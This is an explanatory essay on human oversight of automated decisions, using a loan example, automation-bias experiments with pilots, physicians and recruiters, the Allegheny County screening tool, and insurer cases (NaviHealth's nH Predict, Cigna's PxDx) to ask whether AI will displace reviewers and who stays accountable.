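# Will AI replace human oversight of automated decisions, and who would then be accountable?

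## Where people enter an automated decision, and the claim that AI will replace them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions, or to do most of the work of making them. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies to assess claims, and employers to sort job applications. Some of this software applies rules that programmers wrote, and some uses machine learning, in which a program derives a statistical model from past cases and applies it to new ones. Many of these systems still rely on people to enter data, approve results or hear complaints.

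One view is that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over these remaining jobs too, and that nobody will then answer for the decisions. Whether that is right depends a good deal on the job, because people enter an automated decision at several points and can do very different things at each.

### One loan application from start to finish

A decision pipeline is the chain of data inputs, processing steps, model outputs and actions that leads to a decision and its effects. The term comes from *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018), which proposed recording how data moves along the chain. The paper covers more than the model because data often passes between organisations, and after that, people can usually no longer follow it. A faulty reading early in the chain can then cause harm much later, and nobody can trace the harm back to the reading. A point of external human interaction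 is any point where a person outside the automated steps supplies data or approves, corrects, reviews or stops something.

Suppose a man applies to a bank for an £8,000 loan. A model trained on the bank's past loans gives him a score of 640, and the bank lends only at 660 or above.

| Stage | Who is involved | What that person can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry | The applicant, or a clerk who keys in the form | The facts about this applicant; a mistyped income goes straight into the score |
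| Labelling of past cases (done long before he applied) | Analysts who mark old loans as good or bad | What the model learns to treat as a bad loan, for every later applicant |
| Model score | Nobody while the model runs | Nothing |
| Threshold | A risk manager | How many people the bank accepts; a cut-off of 630 lets this man in, along with everyone else between 630 and 660 |
| Approval | A loan officer | This application: approve, refuse or ask for more documents |
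| Appeal | A member of staff who hears complaints | This application, after the refusal |
| Audit | An internal auditor or a bank examiner | Usually nothing for this man; the model, the cut-off or the procedure for later applicants |

Before this man's result takes effect, only the people at data entry and approval can change it without changing other applicants' results, and the clerk can do so only by entering his facts correctly or incorrectly. The analysts and the risk manager have far more influence over the bank's lending as a whole, but they never see his file.

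Banks largely decide for themselves where people enter the process. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures and supervises banks in the United States. According to its handbook for examiners, the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), each bank sets its own cut-off score to suit its appetite for risk and chooses when and where to use scores. Credit card approval may be automated, judgmental (a person weighs the case) or a combination (FDIC, 2024). The examiners treat the cut-off and overrides as separate topics. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the machine's output, for instance when the officer lends to the man with a score of 640 because his low score reflects a bill he has since paid.

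British data protection law attaches extra conditions to a solely automated decision, meaning one with no meaningful human involvement, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, sets out in draft what counts as involvement. Under the draft, designing or building the system does not count, because that happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Nor does merely entering the data. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Of the people in the table, therefore, only the loan officer can keep the man's refusal from being classed as solely automated.

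It probably would not help the bank to argue that it made the decision itself when it set the cut-off at 660. The ICO accepts that reasoning for a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to take, because the till only applies the shop's decision. But the bank's cut-off is applied to a score that is an evaluation of the applicant, and that evaluation makes the output a decision in the ICO's sense.

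The appeal comes too late to change how the law classifies the refusal, but the bank must still offer one. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists four safeguards for solely automated decisions with significant effects: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

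A person is in the loop if each decision needs her approval, on the loop if she watches the system and intervenes in some decisions, and out of the loop if she has no part in individual decisions. A loan officer who must approve every loan is in the loop. An officer who watches decisions on a screen and can stop any that look odd is on the loop. If the bank grants or refuses loans on the system's score alone, its staff are out of the loop, even though the risk manager revises the cut-off every quarter.

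A bank may do all three for different products, and there is a case for that. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, wants oversight to match the risk. It calls for more formal and fail-safe arrangements where a system could seriously affect people's rights, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere (EDPS, 2026).

Human oversight means monitoring an automated system with the ability to intervene, override it or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be deliberate, so an organisation must assign somebody the job and train her for it. Terms such as "human in the loop" describe a person's place in the process, but not whether she can do anything useful there. Oversight is meaningful if she has the authority, competence, time and information to change the outcome. It is nominal if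 the human step exists on paper but could rarely change anything. The ICO's tests are similar and apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks do not satisfy them.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) instead calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of the decisions. A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority could meet the other definition and still make the decisions worse. Capacity is easier to check from outside, but improvement is presumably why anyone wants a reviewer.

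Human oversight was nominal in Poland's public employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Britain, a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, though the scale of the problem is unknown.

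Even a reviewer under no pressure from managers may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating, which the EDPS presents as a classic case of automation bias. That goes slightly beyond the reported facts, since officers would also follow an accurate tool most of the time. To distinguish deference from reasonable agreement, one has to examine what reviewers do when the machine is wrong.

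### A forecast and a consequence

The displacement claim is that AI components will take over the points of human interaction as automation advances. People who make this claim usually add that accountability will weaken as a result. That second claim needs its own evidence, because either can be true without the other. In Poland, the advisers kept their posts but still could not do much checking. A bank could stop using loan officers altogether and still have to justify its refusals to a regulator with the power to fine it.

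*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) lists as a known problem in software engineering that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it, which is one reason to expect AI to replace human reviewers. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, doubt that it makes sense to call any decision fully automated, because a responsible human always controls the automation. But their objection is about control, and it could be correct even if AI replaced every loan officer.

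### Four things that can happen to the loan officer

The bank can remove her and lend or refuse on the score alone, so that nobody looks at the application before the applicant gets an answer. A fixed rule or a simple points table could make this decision without AI.

It can also keep her in name only. She still clicks "approve", but she has ninety seconds per file and a manager who dislikes overrides. The number of staff stays the same, so anyone who measures displacement by counting jobs will miss the change.

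Or the bank moves her to another stage, where she checks monthly samples, hears appeals or tests the next version of the model. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a real-time layer, where someone corrects single outputs before they cause harm, a systemic layer, where someone watches performance over many cases and has the model retrained or redesigned, and a compliance layer, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties. An officer who moves from real-time to systemic oversight can no longer correct the decision about the man with 640, but she gains some influence over the decisions about everybody after him. Whether she catches more errors after the move depends on the kind of error. A slow drift against one group of applicants is nearly invisible in a single file and fairly easy to find in ten thousand. She would be more likely to catch a mistyped income in her old role,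 because it is fairly easy to notice when reading that one file and nearly invisible among thousands.

Finally, the bank can replace her with an AI reviewer, a model or classifier that checks, approves or blocks the output of another automated step. This second system reads the application and the score in her place and holds back the cases that look wrong.

Only this last change clearly fits the displacement claim. Removal fits it if an AI model now makes the choice that the officer used to make. A nominal role can easily be mistaken for evidence against displacement because a person's name is still on the form. Moving an officer to another stage can look like displacement, even though the officer is still working there. Banks can also combine these changes, for example by giving routine approvals to an AI reviewer and moving the officers to appeals.

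### What it means to be accountable

The second half of the claim needs a definition of accountability, a word people use for almost any good quality in an institution. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

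Suppose the man who scored 640 complains and a regulator takes up his case. The bank has to explain how it reached the refusal. The regulator can ask why the cutoff is 660 and whether the officer opened the file. It then judges whether the refusal was sound, and the bank may face a fine or bad publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but parliament can put pressure on the minister who can. Accountability in this sense also concerns past conduct, so consulting customers before launching a new model does not count, though it may be worthwhile.

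Accountability differs from responsibility, liability and transparency. Responsibility concerns who did something or had control over it, and so who may deserve blame. A risk manager can be responsible for a badly chosen cut-off without anyone asking her to explain it. (Loi and Spielkamp instead treat responsibility as one part of accountability, along with answerability and exposure to sanctions.) Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm, and a bank can pay compensation without explaining anything. Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but a bank could publish its entire scoring formula and never face a question about it, because publication does not by itself give anyone the job of asking.

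An AI reviewer is a poor fit for the role of actor. Singh and colleagues write that the law generally holds people and organisations to account, whether for their own actions or for those of machines under their control. A model can produce an explanation on request, but a regulator cannot fine it or end its career. If the bank replaces the officer with an AI reviewer, someone else has to be accountable in her place, such as the risk manager, the bank as a whole, or perhaps the company that sold the software. If none of them controlled or could have foreseen what the machine did, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

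Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee a good explanation either. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a human resources employee in a public body who ranks job candidates with rating software. She is poorly trained, management encourages her to use the software for everything, and she has no time to do otherwise. When asked, she gives her reasons honestly, but they are worth little because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post she is filling. The rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation from her department, but her boss, who decided her training and time limits, does not have to give one.

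## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Researchers test whether reviewers catch machine errors either by planting mistakes in a machine's output and counting how many the reviewers find, or by studying what users did when a real system went wrong. In most of the experiments, people missed a large share of the errors. Reviewers did better in the best field study, probably because they could look up the facts behind the machine's score.

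### Pilots and plant operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant may add to the problems with its human operator. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These often include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

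Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, whereas a beginner's output swings around the target. But skills fade without practice, so Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now be an inexperienced one. He also has to step in just when something has gone wrong, so he faces an unusual problem with rusty skills. This argument is about control rooms and isn't a test of reviewers, but something similar could easily happen to a loan officer who has spent five years approving scores without working out a decision herself.

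In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people monitor a flight with and without a computer's help. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The students without the computer did better.

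People with such an aid can make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the computer did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the computer's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. A related report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, adds that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly, which was most of the time, and harmed performance when it failed.

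Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found that the crews were just as likely to make both omission and commission errors. Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. That makes some sense, since omission errors occur when the computer gives no advice to distrust.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability makes people check more carefully, using pilots trained on computerised cockpits. The accountability they imposed had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this finding comes from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared,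 which is a problem for any court or regulator that relies on a reviewer's account of what she checked.

### Doctors with an unreliable assistant

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to get steadily worse. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra hint that something had broken.

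The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block of recordings to 58.3% in the last. They were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks, so they did catch some of its errors, but they were less accurate than physicians who had not yet seen its advice. Schlicker and colleagues had half the participants answer before the AI's recommendation appeared, and those first answers showed no significant decline over the 40 recordings. In the first block, where the AI was 90% accurate, the physicians would have done better by accepting all its recommendations.

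Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's advice was also meant to keep them from relying on it too much. The idea, known as cognitive forcing, is that a doctor who has already committed to an answer will treat the AI's advice as a second opinion instead of a starting point. Overall, the two groups did about equally well, but in the last block the physicians who answered first scored 52.1%, against 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

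A possible reason is that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. As its advice got worse, their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the system, perhaps because of the 96% figure. The authors call this interpretation tentative. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and even when asked directly, only 37.5% said they had noticed a change in the system. The AI was wrong on all ten cases in the last block, so a physician who realised this could have got every one right by answering the opposite.

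The trial has limits. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult. The AI's accuracy also fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, unlike most real malfunctions, which may be subtler or intermittent. A subtler fault would presumably be harder to notice, but a doctor on a ward would also have more information.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes other research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment, especially when it came with an explanation written by a language model. The evidence on forming a view first is therefore mixed, and a hospital that adopts the practice should probably measure whether it works there.

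Experienced reviewers catch more machine errors than beginners, but they can still miss over half. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

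There is less evidence that training reviewers or giving them explanations helps. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in how language models work and fail were given six diagnostic cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. In a newsletter summary of the trial, Patel says the training did not stop them from anchoring on wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Explaining the predictions raised it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

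*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so hospitals cannot count on doctors to learn from the AI's mistakes as they work.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, although Ben Green and others have criticised oversight policies for assuming that people can do the job. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this assumption in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to from each pair (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

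The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that tested whether they repaid money entrusted to them. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

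The warning seems to have made little difference, because the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals followed neither version of the AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute this behavior to algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Their result shows that a biased system can shift outcomes even when its users mostly ignore it, because a small influence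 in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

In a University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

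The Joint Research Centre's team also interviewed 13 of the professionals. When their own sense of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and they complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. Without that feedback, a reviewer cannot find out which overrides were mistakes.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

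The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether the county should investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

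A technical fault, discovered later, had caused some database queries to return zeros instead of real values. As a result, the tool had shown screeners scores that were too low or too high, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the actions they had taken. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool arrived.

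The screeners used the tool but did not follow it blindly. The county kept investigating about 45% of calls, but among the cases that the correct calculation would have marked as mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners declined to investigate 34% of all the cases labelled mandatory, and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The screeners seem to have been better at spotting danger when the score was too low than at clearing families when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. Their judgment was supported when social workers visited families in that band and took on more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. When scores were too high, the screeners showed no such clear pattern except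 in the top band.

These results could occur without a screener noticing that a score was wrong. If she weighed the call and the records for herself, her decisions would follow the real risk, so they would differ more often from wrong scores than from correct ones. The effect on families is the same whether or not she noticed the errors.

Why did the screeners do better than most people in the laboratory? They had several advantages:

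- They heard the call, which was not an input to the score.
- They could open the county's records and see the correct history even when the tool had counted it as zero.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.
- They had the authority to disagree, although for a "mandatory" case they had to persuade a supervisor.

The information reviewers had is probably the most important of these. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately showed the recruiters and bankers the same attributes they had given the generic AI. The reviewers had no other information to correct it with, so when they departed from its advice they were mostly adding their own preferences. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had only a recording and a few facts about the patient. The screeners in Allegheny County could look up the facts that the fault had wiped out, which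 made the errors unusually easy to correct. Errors from a model that had learned a wrong pattern from accurate records would have been harder to catch.

The screeners' earlier training also makes Bainbridge's worry relevant here. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived, who have never made the decision without a score, would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data. The study is retrospective, and nobody varied the screeners' time, access or training to see which of them mattered.

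*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed for an effective overseer. She must be able to intervene, know enough to see when she should, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly. The Allegheny screeners plausibly met all four. But the study's own participants, who had to check an AI's marking of student tests, had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found it ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not measure how many errors they caught, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing the job well at that speed.

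### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

A reviewer can do harm as well as good, because she sometimes overturns a decision that was right. Whether she lowers the error rate depends on three numbers. Suppose that the machine gets a share *p* of yes-or-no decisions wrong, that the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, and that she wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is then

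*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

and this is lower than *p* only if

*p* · *c* > (1 − *p*) · *f*.

The left side is the errors she removes, and the right side is the errors she adds. Review therefore helps only if the machine's error rate, *p*, is above *f* / (*c* + *f*).

A hypothetical loan officer corrects 30% of a model's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, 1,000 applications contain 200 errors. She corrects 60 of them but overturns 16 of the 800 correct decisions, which leaves 156 errors and lowers the error rate to 15.6%. If the bank switches to a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, she corrects 15 of its 50 errors but overturns 19 of its 950 correct decisions, which raises the error rate to 5.4%. She is as careful as before, but she has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Her review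 reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than 6.25% of the time.

The mammogram experiment gives real values of *c* and *f* for all three kinds of reader. In that experiment, *c* is the share of mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and *f* is the share rated wrongly when the suggestion was right.

| Readers | *c* | *f* | Error rate above which review helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
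| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

In the set of 40 mammograms that included wrong suggestions, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. On these figures, only the very experienced readers would have improved on the system, with an error rate of 28.7%. Some of the ratings counted as errors may have been small disagreements, because the scale has several categories. Even so, a system that was wrong 28% of the time would be a poor product, and if the system had been more accurate than that, the readers would have made its ratings less accurate.

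Physicians also rejected correct AI answers in the first block of the heart-sound trial. The AI was wrong on 10% of the recordings, and the physicians' final answers were wrong on about 18.5%. They must have rejected about 9.5% of the AI's correct answers even if they corrected none of its errors, and over 20% if they corrected all of them.

Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, used 200 heart ultrasounds, 100 of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI classified all 100 severe cases correctly, so a reviewer of those cases could only add errors. Five cardiologists reported every scan with and without the AI's help. With it, they agreed with each other more and worked faster, but their diagnosis rates did not improve. At least one author is affiliated with Echo IQ, which sells this kind of software,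 so a result that favors the AI over the cardiologists deserves some caution.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covered 106 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. AI assistance can still improve on the person's work, even if the combination does worse than the AI alone. But a bank that already uses whichever does better alone cannot assume that adding the other will help.

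For the displacement claim, this means that the case for keeping a reviewer on every decision weakens as the machine improves, at least if the aim is to minimise errors. It may weaken faster than the formula suggests, since *c* is unlikely to stay at 30%. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of 181 professional recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less incentive to try as the AI gets more accurate, so a better algorithm can produce worse results when paired with a person.

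A bank could instead have the officer review only the applications closest to the cut-off. Suppose that 20 of the good model's 50 errors fall among the closest 100. If the officer reads only those 100, she corrects six errors and wrongly overturns one or two correct decisions. The overall error rate falls from 5% to about 4.6%, so her review helps, whereas it did harm when she read all 1,000 files. This assumes that she is as accurate on borderline cases as on the rest, which is a little optimistic.

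The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with the 5% model, the officer removes 15 errors and adds 19, but her review still reduces total harm if the average error she removes is more than about 1.27 times as harmful as the average error she adds. In medicine, a missed disease is often far worse than an unnecessary test, so a reviewer who catches missed cases can be useful despite raising quite a few false alarms. It also matters who bears the errors, because a recruiter could reduce the total number and still be discriminating if the mistaken overrides all affected foreign applicants.

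Researchers also have to know which decisions were errors, and in Allegheny County that is hard to determine. The score measures risk, but the screener is supposed to consider other things as well, such as what the caller said or whether the county had recently investigated the family. She may therefore be right to drop a case even if its score of 19 was calculated correctly. Counting all such overrides as mistakes would make the screeners look far worse than they were.

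The experiments also don't measure deterrence. A bank has a reason to test a model more carefully before using it if it knows an officer will read the files and may complain about the model. The officer never sees the errors this testing prevents, so a count of her corrections won't include them.

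## Health insurance: reviewers held to an algorithm's estimate

The call screeners in Allegheny County could overrule a risk score, and often did. Case managers at NaviHealth, an American company that manages rehabilitation care for insurers, also used an algorithm's predictions. Former employees say they could often see when a prediction was wrong, but risked their jobs if they acted on that judgment.

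NaviHealth's clients sell Medicare Advantage plans, which provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, through private insurers. Traditional Medicare pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay if the patient needs daily skilled care. Private plans are supposed to cover the same care, but they save money when patients leave early. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the company in a 2023 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist.

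### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

NaviHealth's algorithm is called nH Predict. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and estimates how long the patient will stay and when she should go home. The case manager then follows the patient's progress and collects her records. If the case manager doesn't think the plan should keep paying, a physician employed by NaviHealth as a medical director decides whether to deny further coverage. The patient can appeal to an outside contractor and eventually to a judge.

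Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin who lived alone, went through this process in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth, and nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited that figure and asserted that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help.

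Several people could have changed this outcome, though not equally. Whoever entered Walter's data could only make sure it was accurate, and the estimate would still have been based on other patients. A case manager could have pressed for more time. The medical director could have continued the payments, and the notes gave good grounds for doing so. Security Health Plan could presumably have overruled its contractor. The nursing home's staff knew her condition best but had no say over payment. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

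The estimate was also poor evidence for the decision. Medicare coverage depends on whether the patient still needs daily skilled care, but nH Predict estimates when similar patients left. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out to STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they run out of money or have bad insurance. Even a perfect average is too short for anyone who recovers more slowly than average, and someone had to assess Walter's own recovery to find out whether it was slower.

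### The 3% and 1% targets

Walter's case predates UnitedHealth's ownership and the staff targets, so the targets cannot explain it. Internal documents that STAT obtained show that in 2022 NaviHealth expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

The target applied to the total days across a case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had an estimate of 17 days, the total would be 459 days. A 3% margin would allow about 14 extra days across all 27 patients, and a 1% margin would allow between four and five. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would exceed the 1% margin unless another patient went home early.

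The process protects patients quite well on paper, but a length-of-stay target discourages case managers from approving more care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that its roughly 2,000 case managers (it calls them care coordinators) may approve care but not deny it, and that only its medical directors, about 122 people, can issue a denial. A patient therefore needs to convince just one person to get more care. Under the target, however, every day that a case manager approves beyond the estimate counts against her, while a denial doesn't.

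The former case managers who spoke to STAT described having even less power, saying that medical directors refused most of their requests for longer stays. In 2021, employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

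If the employees are right, the company split what meaningful oversight requires between two people. The case manager had the competence and had often met the patient, but she could not use her judgment freely. The medical director had the authority but not necessarily the information. A qualified person was still involved at each step. The result can be explained without automation bias, because the case managers reportedly disagreed with the algorithm and said so.

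Sending a case to a physician could in effect mean denying it. Until November 2023, NaviHealth did not let its frontline staff approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Staff had to send those requests to medical directors, who almost always denied them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputes this, saying the cases were complex enough to need a physician, but it also says it doesn't know its denial rates.

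The target is also flawed because it measures agreement with the algorithm. When an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave at about that time, and the prediction will look accurate. Meeting the target is therefore not evidence that the estimates are good, and it removes some of the evidence against them, because the long stays a case manager didn't approve never appear in the figures. NaviHealth has not published a study of how well nH Predict performs.

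UnitedHealth rejects this whole account. It told STAT that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that neither the tool nor a performance goal determines them. NaviHealth said that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. A spokesman called the predictions "estimates only" in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

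The documents are good evidence that the target existed, and one lists it among one case manager's goals for the year. The evidence about how strictly managers enforced it is weaker, because it comes mainly from three former case managers. One of them, Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines.

Insurers have a reasonable motive for watching lengths of stay. Nursing homes used to profit by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need. But an insurer could use nH Predict to choose which long stays a physician should examine without grading its staff on how closely their decisions match its predictions.

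### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, also had physicians sign its medical denials. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the conditions Cigna covers it for. Cigna pays if the codes match and sends the claim to a medical director if they don't.

ProPublica (2023), working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which at the average speed is about 40 hours of work. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

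Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had correctly found a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter refers to his records, so someone presumably looked at them that time. A good review evidently requires more than just spending longer than a second on a case.

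Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as code-matching software that uses no artificial intelligence or algorithm, and said that it runs after treatment, so it doesn't cause anyone to go without care. Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks and that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says a physician individually reviews unmatched claims, at most 50 at a time. That limit is consistent with the former doctor's account of signing 50 at once, but it does not establish that anyone opened the files.

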